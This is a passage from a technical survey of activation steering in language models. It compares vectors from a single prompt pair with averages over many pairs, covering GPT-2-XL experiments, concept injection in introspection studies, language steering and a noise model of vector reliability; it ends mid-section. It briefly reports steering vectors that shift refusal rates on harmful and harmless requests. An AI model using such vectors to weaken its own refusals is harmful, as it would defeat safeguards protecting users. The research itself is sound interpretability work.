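Language model arithmetic (LMA) combines the predictions of several models. With an added classifier, it performs best on all four tests, and its text is about as fluent as the unsteered model's. Activation addition reduces toxicity by 20 per cent on RealToxicityPrompts but by only 6 per cent on /pol/, where it also makes the text two and a half times as disfluent.

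Turner and colleagues give three reasons for dropping the claim: stronger methods had come out, the /pol/ results were poor, and the method substantially raises perplexity. Newer methods cannot be the main reason, because PREADD was already in the October table. Under equal conditions, PREADD beats activation addition on three of the four tests and produces more fluent text on all four.

The later table is still decent evidence that a single pair can steer. Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" nearly doubled the rate at which the model reversed a review's sentiment, and reversed it more often than prompting did. Competing methods need a trained classifier or more than one run of the model for each new token, while activation addition needs two extra runs in total. The main weakness of activation addition is the quality of the text it produces. The new abstract is also more cautious about quality,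 adding "sometimes" to the October abstract's claim that steering preserves performance on other tasks.

### Vectors from one prompt in newer models

Much of the recent work with single-pair vectors has aims other than controlling text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in 2025, tested whether the company's Claude models can report a concept that an experimenter has inserted into their activations. Lindsey told the model in the prompt that such insertions were possible and asked whether it detected one.

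Some of the vectors came from single contrast pairs. To make one for capital letters, Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt written in capitals and subtracted those for a control prompt. When the experimenter added this vector, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. Lindsey calls these examples cherry-picked, having chosen the pairs and strengths deliberately, but adds that they weren't especially hard to find.

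The systematic test derived its vectors differently. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey ran the model on one prompt, such as "Tell me about dust.", and recorded the activation at the last token before the model's answer. Lindsey then subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words.

Averaging the baseline over many prompts removes some of the noise. Suppose each prompt's activation contains unwanted variation of size σ, independent of the other prompts. The difference between two single prompts then contains variation of size √2·σ, or about 1.41σ. Replacing the baseline prompt with the average of 100 prompts reduces this to √(1 + 1/100)·σ, or about 1.005σ. Adding more baseline prompts can't bring it below σ, because the target is still a single prompt.

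With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the insertion and named the right concept in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the insertion before writing the word, so that it could not infer the concept from its own text. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an insertion. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model, much deeper than the best layer for the wedding vector in GPT-2-XL.

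The 20 per cent figure measures how well the model reports on its activations, and it understates how often the vectors steer. In one failed trial, Lindsey inserted "ocean", and the model denied any insertion but then wrote "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". At high strengths the concept took over the answer, and "vegetables" led the model to say that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Lindsey also added the vectors while the model answered unrelated yes-or-no questions. With stronger vectors, the model mentioned the concept more often but did not answer "yes" more often.

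The reverse of "Love" minus "Hate" points towards hate because someone chose that contrast, but the reverse of "dust" minus an average of other words has no obvious meaning. At a suitable strength, Opus 4.1 still reported insertions of reversed vectors about as often as insertions of the originals, though the words it named followed no discernible pattern. A report of an insertion is therefore weak evidence that a vector has the intended meaning, and a report that names the correct word is much better evidence.

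Several groups have since used the single-prompt recipe on open models. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, extended it to 500 concepts in Google's Gemma 3 27B, and found moderate detection rates with no false reports. Subtracting a common baseline pushes the average cosine similarity between concept vectors towards zero, so their low average of 0.032 doesn't show that the concepts are unrelated. The standard deviation is more informative. It is 0.281, about 20 times what random directions would show in a space of 5,376 dimensions, so many of the vectors must share sizeable components, with the same or opposite sign. Related meanings probably account for some of this, since most of the concepts come from 20 semantic categories, but variation unrelated to meaning could also contribute.

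The method varies between papers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) records the activation at a noun in a request to say something about it, then subtracts the average activation over all the nouns. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses the prompt "Here is a word:" followed by the concept, with 99 baseline words.

That study also makes the strength easier to interpret. It scales every concept vector to length 1 and then multiplies it by the typical length of the model's activations, so a strength of 4 always adds a vector four times as long as a typical activation. By contrast, Macar and colleagues' concept vectors average 4,664 in length, so their usual coefficient of 4 adds vectors that average more than 18,000. *Can LLMs Introspect?* also scales its vectors to length 1, except in Gemma 3, because that model's activations are so long.

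Detection rates also need careful interpretation when they exclude incoherent responses. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) built its vectors from the difference between concept-related and neutral prompts, in a Qwen and a Llama model, and both models became less coherent as the strength increased. The study calculates detection rates only from responses that are coherent or that deny any capacity for introspection. This is reasonable for studying introspection, but the discarded responses matter as much as the rest when evaluating steering.

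*Latent Introspection* (2026) derives its "cat" vector from many prompt pairs rather than one. It compares "Please talk about cats" with "Please talk about anything", using different openings for the model's reply, and takes the main direction of variation across all the pairs. It then checks that adding the vector makes the model talk about cats before using it for anything else. This check is even more worthwhile when a vector comes from a single prompt, and it takes only a few completions.

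Nearly all the concepts in these studies are words, mostly nouns, and a word is about the easiest thing to put into a single prompt. The results extend Turner and colleagues' findings about topics to much larger models, but they are much weaker evidence that one prompt is enough for a behaviour such as honesty or refusal.

### What "ActAdd" means in recent comparisons

Papers that propose new steering methods often compare them against activation addition (ActAdd), but the name no longer always refers to a vector made from a single pair. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses the name in its original sense, for the difference between two prompts, and then builds its own vectors by averaging. *UniSteer* (2026) uses the mean-difference method as its simple additive baseline and derives the directions from the same data as its other baselines.

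*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) lists ActAdd, with coefficients from −10 to 10, next to two methods that rotate activations. It describes all of them as steering operators, meaning ways of applying a direction. Here ActAdd means only the addition step, and the direction could come from one pair or from hundreds. A benchmark score for ActAdd is therefore evidence about single-pair vectors only if the paper says the direction came from a single pair.

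## How the choice of prompts makes or breaks the vector

"Anger" minus "Calm" makes GPT-2-XL abusive, but the same two words in lower case hardly change its output. The original activation addition experiments used a coefficient of 10 for both pairs. They also showed that the lower-case vector is not short, so its length does not explain its weak effect. Relative to the prompt's own activation, its length peaks at about 1.4 and declines in later layers, while that of the capitalised vector mostly stays between 0.6 and 1.3.

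The vector's length reflects the whole difference between two prompts, and anger may be only a small part of that difference. The pairs also differ in tokenisation. The capitalised pair changes two positions in the user's prompt, while the lower-case pair seems to change only one, because each word, typed with a space in front, seems to be a single token. But being lower-case or a single token doesn't always stop a vector from working, since the very effective wedding vector comes from " weddings", which is both. The cause remains unknown. The two pairs mean the same thing to a reader, so meaning alone is a poor guide to whether a pair will work.

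### Leaving out the opposite

Turner and colleagues list "Love" without "Hate" among their notably ineffective vectors. When they added this vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with a string of insults, including "You are the worst person I've ever met".

This comparison is imperfect because the two vectors also differed in layer and coefficient. The team added the failed vector, which had only a blank as its second prompt, at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3, whereas "Love" minus "Hate" worked at layer 6 with a coefficient of 5. "Love" alone at layer 6, with a coefficient of 10, also produced rather unloving text. So the layer is probably not the whole explanation, but no published pair of completions differs only in whether "Hate" was subtracted.

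Some vectors work well without an opposite, such as the wedding and conspiracy vectors, which both use a blank as the second prompt. A topic can be added to almost any text, but love has to displace the hostility already in "I hate you because". If "Love" minus a blank mostly carries strong feeling towards someone, adding it to a hostile sentence should make the sentence more vehement. The printed insults are consistent with this.

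Word position may also have helped the full pair. The last entry in its steering sequence, a space minus "ate", lines up with the word "hate" in "I hate you because". The vector therefore subtracts five times a hate-related activation where the prompt mentions hate. Some of the method's best-known result could come from this coincidence, but not all of it can, since the same pair also changed the sentiment of film reviews, where the words don't line up this way.

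### When the prompt's own words leak into the output

The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French, and didn't find one. The attempt it published subtracts "My name is" from "Je m'appelle", at layer 6 with a coefficient of 5. With this vector, the model used a word from the French prompt but still wrote in English, saying that the "appelle" is a mare and the "appell" a donkey.

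Some of the successful vectors also leak the wording of their prompts into the output. To stop the model from describing injuries, Turner and colleagues subtracted "I talk about people getting hurt" from "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt". Given a story in which a rock flies towards a child, the steered model wrote that the rock "was never talked about". This avoids the injury, but mainly by repeating the phrase from the pair. The long wedding pair likewise led the model to write about talking about weddings. This leakage is harmless, or even helpful, when the target is a topic, because the words in the prompt belong to the topic, but when the target is a language or a behaviour, the words are only an example of what the experimenter wants.

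A conditional instruction failed more completely. The positive prompt was "Whenever I say the word goose I follow it with the special phrase AAAAHHHH", and the negative prompt was "I can say goose". At layer 10 with a coefficient of 7, the model produced garbled text about raised hands and dying.

The garbled output shows that this vector was harmful at this strength, but it is weak evidence that a single pair cannot produce conditional behaviour. The positive prompt is much longer than the negative one, so for most of its length the method subtracts only padding and adds nearly the full activations of a long sentence, multiplied by seven. The test text mentions "geese" but never "goose", so even a model that obeyed the rule would have had no reason to use the phrase. The team also does not report whether GPT-2-XL, which was not trained to follow instructions, obeys the rule when someone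 types it as a prompt.

### Why later attempts at French succeeded

Another experimenter soon got GPT-2-small to switch into something like French, using three sentences from Wikipedia and their translations. For each sentence, he wrote a series of versions that began in English and switched to French at different points, then subtracted the all-English sentence from each. He added all the differences at once, 56 additions in total. Unlike "Je m'appelle", these examples show the switch between languages, and they do so in varied vocabulary.

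When the original team tried the same additions on GPT-2-XL, the results depended heavily on the layer. At layer 6, where "Je m'appelle" had failed, the additions only scattered a few French words through the text. At layer 20, the model switched to French fairly quickly. Both models wrote poor French when steered, because a vector can't supply a skill that the model lacks. Their French was also poor without steering, and the small model drifted into Spanish when given a French prompt.

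Later methods use far more text. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) starts from texts that are translations of one another, on the reasoning that their activations should differ mainly in how the model represents the language. If v(l) is the average activation for language l, the study estimates the shared content c by averaging over all the languages, and subtracts it:

r(l) = v(l) − c

With only French and English, c is (v(French) + v(English))/2, so

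r(French) = (v(French) − v(English))/2

"Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" computes the same thing from a single sentence, apart from the factor of two, which the coefficient can absorb, so the design of the failed pair was reasonable. Subtraction removes what the two sentences share, but "appelle" occurs in only one of them, so its effect remains. Averaging over a large collection of sentences leaves the language, because no individual word contributes much to the average. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) uses a similar method with 11 languages, subtracting the average of all the other languages from each language's average.

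*CLaS-Bench* (2026) measures how well such vectors work. It asks a model 70 questions in each of 32 languages, steers it towards a target language, and combines two scores, one for how often the answers are in that language and one for how relevant they are. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, mean-difference vectors computed from 10 million tokens per language scored 96.4 out of 100 for French, while asking for French in the prompt scored about 67.

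The number of examples may not explain the whole difference from the failed pair, because Llama 3.1 is also a much more capable model than GPT-2-XL. A large amount of text doesn't guarantee success either. The *CLaS-Bench* vectors scored only 32.9 for Georgian and 49.8 for Swahili. The model could write both languages, since an English request in the prompt scored 80.3 and 83.8. The layer also has to be right. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), which took differences between sets of sentences, steering succeeded at only 20 to 40 per cent of layers on average. The failure with "Je m'appelle" thus had at least three plausible causes: the weaker model, the choice of layer and the use of a single pair.

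### Why one pair can't separate the concept from everything else

Statisticians speak of confounding when two possible causes always occur together, so that the data cannot show which one is responsible. A contrast pair has this problem whenever its prompts differ in more than the intended concept. Write u for the part of the difference that comes from the concept and b for the part that comes from everything else, such as length, syntax, particular words and format. The experimenter observes only their sum:

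d = u + b

Any split of d between u and b fits this one observation equally well. A larger coefficient doesn't help, since it multiplies both parts.

A second prompt pair helps if it reverses the unintended difference between the prompts in the first pair, so that this difference cancels out when the pairs are averaged. Mean-difference steering does this with the answer letters A and B by balancing them across pairs. However, the experimenter has to know what the unintended difference is in order to reverse it.

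Careful matching reduces b but seldom removes it. The two Eiffel Tower prompts differ only in their last word, "Rome" or "France". But Rome is a city and France is a country, so the vector may also push towards cities in general, which would fit the completion in which visitors were sent to Florence.

### Building contrasts that differ in one respect

*AutoLexSteer* treats constructing contrasts as the central problem in steering. Its main task is to replace one word with another in a model's completions, such as "treasury" with "bank". Such words have no natural pair of opposed answers to compare, so the method borrows from hangman and gives the model clues to guess from. The positive list might be "money, finance, teller, account", which suggests a bank, and the negative list "money, finance, bonds, reserve", which suggests a treasury. The shared clues keep both lists in the same area of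 meaning and should cancel, so the vector should come from the clues that differ.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words. Four filters then remove unsuitable ones:

1. Fixed rules reject lists that contain either answer, a close synonym or a vague clue such as "thing", and pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
2. GPT-4o checks the surviving pairs for leaked answers, poor balance and clues that don't fit.
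3. A simple classifier tries to tell positive from negative lists using the steered model's own activations. If it cannot do so well enough, the method discards the contrast, since a difference the model doesn't register is unlikely to produce a useful vector.
4. A final check removes near-duplicates.

About 130 of the 500 pairs were kept. Some of the others were rejected only for being repetitive, but a capable model wrote the pairs from detailed instructions, so the low yield suggests that a plausible-looking pair often has something wrong with it.

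On Llama-3.1-8B, *AutoLexSteer* compares its hangman vectors with a cruder contrast, the difference between the embeddings of the two words. GPT-4o rated how clearly each completion had shifted to the target word, from 0 to 2. Where the text already suggested the target, the hangman vectors averaged 1.28 and the embedding vectors 0.43. One example shows that the cruder contrast can fail to separate a word's senses. The unsteered model continued "The government moved public reserves to the" with "treasury". The embedding vector produced "bank" in the sense of a riverbank, while the hangman vector produced the financial sense.

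The clue format also steered behaviour better than mean-difference vectors built from the usual multiple-choice questions. It raised the refusal score on harmful requests from 0.46 to 1.66, compared with 1.36 for the usual method, and caused about half as much refusal on harmless ones (0.28 against 0.58). Both methods average over many examples, so much of this gain probably comes from the contrasts themselves. The study calls its behavioural results preliminary, and they cover only two behaviours.

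Even when the contrasts are well filtered, how well a vector works depends on the word it steers away from. A vector built from "treasury" and "bank" turned text about treasuries into text about banks, but it often failed when the model would otherwise have written "lender" or "branch". The study calls this a single-pair problem, where "pair" means a pair of words; each vector already averages about 130 pairs of prompts. Vectors towards "bank" from five different starting words had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Averaging the five vectors for each target word improved the results, even for starting words that the method had not used.

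### Seven ways of asking, similar results on average

If wording matters this much, different prompt formats should produce vectors of different quality. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each prompt format included at least one of three ingredients: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. This gives seven formats, since without any of the three a prompt's positive and negative versions would be identical.

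For each format and behaviour, the team averaged 250 pairs into a vector, then used 500 questions to measure how far steering shifted the model's preference between the two answers. All seven formats shifted it in the right direction on average, and none was clearly the best. Yet the vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Vectors from similar formats were more alike. Some of the difference comes from where the team recorded the activations. In formats with a filled-in answer, the recording came after the model had processed the answer, while in the others it came before the model had produced one.

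Two nearly perpendicular vectors can both work if each has a modest component along the same useful direction. If two vectors of length 1 each have a component *a* along that direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine similarity is *a*². A similarity of 0.07 gives an *a* of about 0.26, so most of each vector would be specific to its format.

The study compared formats, each averaged over 250 pairs, so its results don't show that any single pair will do, whatever its wording. When Braun and colleagues used only 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples, still more than a single pair, vectors from the same format varied enough to hide the differences between formats.

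Although the prompt formats had similar average effects, their vectors may help on different questions. In his thesis, Braun found that the formats tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. The agreement was much weaker across individual questions, where the effects of the vectors from five worked examples correlated negatively with those of many others. About a third of all answers moved the wrong way, even though the average effect was positive.

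### What makes a pair more likely to work

The choice of behaviour probably matters more than the wording of the prompts. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, Braun found that about half the answers moved in the wrong direction, and for some formats the average effect was negative. Better wording is unlikely to make such behaviours steerable. Topics and sentiment are safer targets for a single pair, and it helps to check first that the model can produce the desired output when asked directly.

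The two prompts should share a sentence frame and have the same number of tokens, which requires checking the tokenised text, not just the words. The negative prompt should describe what the model would otherwise write, such as "Hate" for a hostile prompt or "treasury" for a sentence about public reserves. It can be blank when the aim is only to introduce a topic. The words of the positive prompt may leak into the output, so it is safer to choose words that would be welcome there, such as " weddings" rather than "Je m'appelle".

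No single word captures a behaviour such as honesty so neatly. In a chat model, the best starting point may be a pair of opposite instructions in front of the same question. In Braun's thesis, when the prompts contained instructions but no filled-in answer, the average vector from only 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the average from 500 for most behaviours. Some of that agreement arises because the same instructions recur across a behaviour's questions, so adding more questions cannot average out the effects of the instructions' length and phrasing. Including a second version of the instructions in different words might cancel some of those effects.

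## How far one pair's direction lies from the average of many

Averaging the differences from many contrast pairs keeps the part they share and shrinks the part specific to each pair. How far a single pair's direction lies from the average depends mainly on the size of its specific part relative to the shared part, and published measurements allow a rough estimate of that ratio.

### A simple noise model

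Write dᵢ for the difference from the i-th pair, m for the part that all the pairs share, and eᵢ for the deviation:

dᵢ = m + eᵢ

The average of n pairs is m plus the average of their n deviations. The squared length of that average deviation is the sum of n terms of the form ‖eᵢ‖²/n² (the double bars mean length), plus cross terms between different pairs. If the deviations are independent, average to zero over many pairs, and have a mean squared length of s², the cross terms cancel on average, so the average deviation has a mean squared length of s²/n.

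In a space with thousands of dimensions, a deviation spread over many of them is almost perpendicular to m. By Pythagoras's theorem, the averaged vector therefore has a length of about √(‖m‖² + s²/n), and its component along m is about ‖m‖. Its cosine similarity with m is the ratio of the two:

cos ≈ ‖m‖ / √(‖m‖² + s²/n) = 1 / √(1 + s²/(n‖m‖²))

For a given number of pairs, the cosine similarity with m depends only on the ratio r = s²/‖m‖². If r is 24, for example, a typical deviation is about 4.9 times as long as the shared part, and a single pair's direction has a cosine similarity with m of 1/√25, or 0.20 (about 78 degrees). Averaging ten pairs raises the similarity to 0.54 (about 57 degrees), and averaging a hundred raises it to 0.90 (about 26 degrees).

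A single pair whose direction has a cosine of 0.20 with m still contains real information about m, since two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Most of the pair's direction, however, is unrelated to m. Adding more pairs brings quickly diminishing returns. With r = 24, getting from 0.90 to 0.95 takes about 120 further pairs, and reaching 0.99 takes nearly 1,200 in total.

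### What Braun's measurements imply for one pair

The best data for estimating r come from Braun, who tested how quickly mean-difference vectors converge as pairs are added. For each of his 36 behaviours, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs at layer 13 of the Llama 2 7B chat model. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size, and compared each subset's average with the reference. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

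These scores are slightly flattering, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. A subset of 100 supplies a fifth of the vector that serves as its own benchmark. Under the noise model, the expected cosine between a subset of n pairs and the full 500 is

√( (1 + r/500) / (1 + r/n) )

With r = 24, this gives cosines of 0.92 for 100 pairs and 0.95 for 150, whereas the cosines with m itself would be 0.90 and 0.93. The illustration's ratio of 24 is therefore about the highest at which a behaviour would have reached 0.95 in Braun's observations. Most behaviours did reach it, so for most of them a single pair should have a cosine of at least 0.20.

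Braun also plotted the cosine between each of 250 differences and their mean. The cosines were clearly higher for the six most steerable behaviours than for the six least steerable, where some differences were perpendicular to the mean. His measurements of length give rough values for these cosines. For any set of vectors, the average component along their mean exactly equals the length of that mean, regardless of the noise model. If the individual differences are about equally long, as they were for most pairs within a behaviour, a typical cosine is roughly the length of the mean divided by the length of a single difference.

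For the most steerable behaviours, a single difference was about twice as long as the mean vector, which implies a cosine of about 0.5. For the least steerable it was more than four times as long, which implies a cosine below 0.25. In the noise model, these correspond to ratios of about 3 and more than 15:

| Ratio r | One pair | Ten pairs | 100 pairs | Pairs needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
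| 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 13 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 64 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.90 | about 102 |

The number of pairs needed varies several-fold between behaviours, so a rule such as "use 100 pairs" calls for more pairs than some of them need.

The format of the prompts can matter even more. All these figures come from pairs with a filled-in answer. Braun found a cosine above 0.95 with only ten pairs when the prompts had opposite instructions and no filled-in answer. Under the same formula, that requires a ratio of about 1.1 or less, so a single pair of this kind should have a cosine of about 0.7 with the average. But m then includes the wording of the repeated instructions, so a single pair can be very close to an average that partly represents that wording instead of what the vector is meant to capture.

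The same effect may explain a more optimistic result from Braun and colleagues, who report cosines above 0.99 between vectors built from samples of 200 to 500 examples. With r = 24, the cosine between vectors from two separate samples of 200 pairs would be only about 0.89. However, several of the formats in that study include instructions, and large samples from a set of 1,000 questions also overlap.

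### Why the figures may not apply to "Love" and "Hate"

When the answer is filled in, the two prompts of a pair differ only in the answer token, which is A or B for some behaviours and Yes or No for others. The difference between A and B averages to zero over a balanced set, as the noise model requires, but it lies in few dimensions, and pairs with the same target letter share it.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Let m have length 1, the letter part length 4, and everything else a squared length of 8, so that r is still 16 + 8 = 24. Two pairs with the same target letter then have a cosine of (1 + 16)/25 = 0.68, and two pairs with opposite letters have a cosine of (1 − 16)/25 = −0.60. The average over all combinations is 0.04, the same as with ordinary noise. But someone who happened to write two pairs with B as the target would see a cosine of 0.68 and might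 conclude that the agreement came from the behaviour, when it came mostly from the letter B.

Answer tokens may add this kind of variation. Braun found that adding a filled-in answer to prompts with instructions generally slowed convergence.

The pair "Love" and "Hate" has no answer letters, so its vector avoids that source of deviation. But the pair lacks the long shared question that holds the rest of the context fixed in Braun's pairs, and its two words differ in tokenisation as well as meaning. Activation addition also produces a separate vector for each position, so there isn't a single difference to compare with an average. Braun's figures don't show which of these considerations matters most, and a cosine of 0.2 or 0.5 shouldn't be taken as an estimate for single-word pairs.

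### Why a poorly aligned vector can still steer

With r = 24, the raw difference from a single pair has a cosine of only 0.20 with m, but it is five times as long. With the same coefficient, it therefore pushes the activations as far along m as the averaged vector does, not a fifth as far. The cosine is low because the raw difference also has a large component perpendicular to m.

Whether the rest matters depends on how later layers respond to it. For a small push, the change in the target behaviour is approximately

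c · (g·m + g·e)

where g is the direction in which a change to the activation most increases the behaviour, and the dots between vectors are dot products, which are zero for perpendicular vectors. If the deviation e is nearly perpendicular to g, the second term almost vanishes and the pair steers about as well as the average. This is plausible when e is a jumble of small, unrelated differences, and it fits a control test in which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found that vectors made from randomly relabelled examples barely changed the output of two Gemma models.

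Even a deviation that no later layer responds to has a cost, though, because of layer normalisation. Suppose the original activation has length 1 and m has length 0.2, with all the parts perpendicular to one another. The table gives the share of the next layer's normalised input that comes from the prompt's own content and from m, where the squares of all the shares, including the deviation's, add up to 1:

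| Vector | Coefficient | Prompt's content | Shared direction m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of very many pairs | 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Average of very many pairs | 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One pair, r = 24 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| One pair, r = 24 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The averaged vector with a coefficient of 5 and the single pair with a coefficient of 1 reduce the prompt's content equally, but the averaged vector adds five times as much of m. No coefficient can raise the single pair's share of m above 0.20, because that is its cosine with m. A single pair can therefore be enough for a behaviour that needs only a small push along m but inadequate for one that needs a large push.

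The argument fails altogether when the deviation itself affects the model's behaviour. For example, a pair's vector might push towards the letter B as well as towards impatience. The two effects add up on questions where the impatient answer is B, but oppose each other where it is A. If the push towards B is stronger, steering makes the model more likely to choose the patient answer on those latter questions.

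An evaluation can easily miss the answer letter's contribution to a single-pair vector. If A and B are equally common as target answers in the test questions, that contribution cancels in the average, and the vector appears to work about as well as one from 250 pairs. The share of answers that moved in the wrong direction would reveal the problem, since it could be close to half. For a single-pair vector, that share is at least as informative as the average effect.

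### Agreement between pairs predicts how well the average steers

The ratio r is also related to how well a behaviour can be steered. For each of the 36 behaviours, Braun measured directional agreement, the mean cosine between the individual differences and the resulting vector, and compared it with how well the vector steered the model on new questions. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way, and both correlations were statistically significant.

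For the six most steerable behaviours, steering raised the target answer's logit (the model's raw token score) relative to the other answer's by 2.12 to 3.15 on average, which multiplies the odds of the target answer by roughly 8 to 23. Steering moved between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent of answers in this group the wrong way. Across the whole collection, the share for individual behaviours ranged from 3 to 50 per cent.

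Braun also found that the vectors for steerable behaviours converge with fewer pairs. In the noise model, the same ratio determines both how well pairs agree and how fast the vector converges, so this is not really a separate finding. But it helps anyone working with little data, because the behaviours for which one pair comes closest to the average tend to be those that the average steers well.

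However, part of the correlation between agreement and effect size comes from how the effect was measured. When the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel, so the mean vector is short. Braun added each vector with a multiplier of 1, leaving its length unchanged, so behaviours with low agreement were also steered less strongly. The share of answers that moved the wrong way is a fairer test because, when steering is weak, it depends on the vector's direction and hardly at all on its length. This share also correlated with agreement, so the relationship probably isn't just an effect of length.

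A related measure, the discriminability index, also predicted steerability. To compute it, Braun projected the positive and negative activations onto the line through their means, then divided the distance between the means by the typical spread within each group. The two groups were clearly apart on this line for steerable behaviours but overlapped for the least steerable ones. A classifier trained on the same activations could still find other directions that separated the overlapping groups completely. Perfect separation on the training data does not show that the model represents the behaviour along some better direction, because a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

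A study of a newer model seems to contradict these findings. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles, roles such as pirate and vegan, and famous people such as Marie Curie. They tested whether larger separation between the positive and negative examples went with better steering, and found a correlation of −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero.

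The paper describes separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the examples express the trait. Neither measures whether the examples point the same way, so the two results are compatible. A difference can be long because of m or because of the deviation, and with r = 24 the deviation accounts for 96 per cent of the squared length. Having the largest difference is therefore not a good reason to prefer one candidate pair over the others.

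Agreement can't be measured with only one pair, but a second pair is enough for a rough estimate. If two pairs follow the noise model, the cosine between their differences is about 1/(1 + r), and each difference's cosine with m is about the square root of that. A cosine of 0.25 between the two differences would suggest that each has a cosine of 0.5 with the average of many. The estimate assumes that the pairs are independent and can be wrong when they aren't, as the example of the two pairs with the letter B shows.

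### How performance changes with the number of examples

A vector's direction can keep shifting after the behaviour has stopped improving, so studies that measure performance usefully complement Braun's convergence test. The studies below differ in models, behaviours and scoring, and in most of them the smallest sample is much larger than a single pair.

In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used steering vectors to help train models towards a chosen style, such as expert-level explanations. They took the model's own solutions and had Claude rewrite each one twice, once for an expert and once for a beginner. They then averaged the differences over 200 such pairs to get the vector. When they varied the number of pairs, the expertise score rose quickly and then levelled off. This happened after the first 100 to 150 pairs according to a caption, but after 20 to 50 according to the text.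 Both figures fall within the range that Braun's data would suggest, so his results don't show which is right. Either way, one pair would fall in the steep part of the curve, where each additional pair helps most.

Bas and Novak varied both the coefficient and the number of examples. Vectors from small sets worked best at low coefficients, and the text deteriorated as the coefficient rose. Vectors from larger sets kept improving at higher coefficients before their text deteriorated too. The published curves cover one behaviour, a vegan persona, so the result may not hold equally for the others.

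This is what one would expect from the normalisation example. A noisy vector displaces the prompt's content without adding much of m, and a cleaner one can be scaled up further before the text suffers. But the vectors' lengths may also explain some of the difference in the best coefficient. Averages of fewer pairs are longer, and the study found that the raw difference shrank as the set grew. With r = 24, the average of ten pairs is 1.84 times as long as m and the average of 100 pairs is 1.11 times as long. If nobody rescales the vectors, a coefficient of 5 on the ten-pair vector adds as much as a coefficient of about 8 on the hundred-pair one. Comparing vectors scaled to the same length would separate the two explanations.

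The examples in that study are also not fully independent, because the full set for each behaviour gets its 200 examples by combining five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions. Adding questions cannot average out the peculiarities of those ten prompts, so the n in the noise model should be the number of truly different pairs.

Yang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Their full dataset has 144 labelled responses for each concept, or 72 pairs. They rebuilt the vectors from 6, 12, 36 and 72 responses and calculated how much of the improvement from the full dataset each method kept. They measured improvement with a score from 0 to 2 that combines how clearly the concept appears, whether the answer is relevant and whether it is fluent. On the larger model, mean-difference steering kept a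 relatively large share of its effect with a few examples. Several methods that learn their intervention by gradient descent, including the fine-tuning method LoRA, needed more data to approach their full performance.

However, even the full effect of averaging many examples can be small. In a separate test with 24 responses per concept, the mean-difference vectors improved the score by 0.209 on the larger model and 0.027 on the smaller one, while describing the concept in a prompt improved it by 1.062 and 0.785. The gain on the smaller model was also less than the standard deviation between vectors built from different sets of 24 responses (0.039). Not all of that variation comes from the choice of examples, since the randomly relabelled control varied nearly as much (0.034), presumably in part because the model's answers are random. Even so, a gain of 0.027 is too small to rely on for any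 single concept.

In another of the study's tests, which used all 144 responses, the mean-difference gains were 0.346 on the larger model and 0.219 on the smaller. With 24 responses, the gains were about 60 per cent of that on the larger model and about an eighth on the smaller. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different evaluation prompts, but the gap between the models is large enough to suggest that the amount of data needed depends on the model as well as on the behaviour.

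Yang and colleagues chose each method's steering strength using the full dataset and kept it fixed for the smaller ones. This means that only the amount of data varies within each method, but it also disadvantages vectors from few examples if they work best at lower strengths, as they did in the vegan experiment. A person with only three pairs would normally adjust the strength for their vector and might get better results than these.

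In work on robots, it is also unclear what to count as an example. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steer models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They normally use 15 training runs for each task, some successful and some failed, and improve average success rates by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots. A single run provides much more data than a pair of words, because the model produces a new activation at every step of generating an action. Fifteen runs therefore supply far more than 15 activations, although those from the same run are hardly independent.

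The method also multiplies the activation by a matrix instead of adding a vector to it. The matrix preserves the directions in which successful runs vary and weakens those typical of failures. The method outperformed mean-difference steering, which Miao and colleagues attribute to success and failure differing along several directions in these models, not just one. The noise model assumes a single shared direction m, and extra pairs only improve the estimate of m. If a behaviour needs several directions, a vector from a thousand pairs will estimate m very accurately but still won't be enough.

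## Fitting a vector to one example by gradient descent

Instead of subtracting activations, an experimenter can fix the output in advance and use gradient descent to search for a vector that produces it.

The example consists of a prompt x and a completion y, with tokens y₁ to y_T. The procedure is short:

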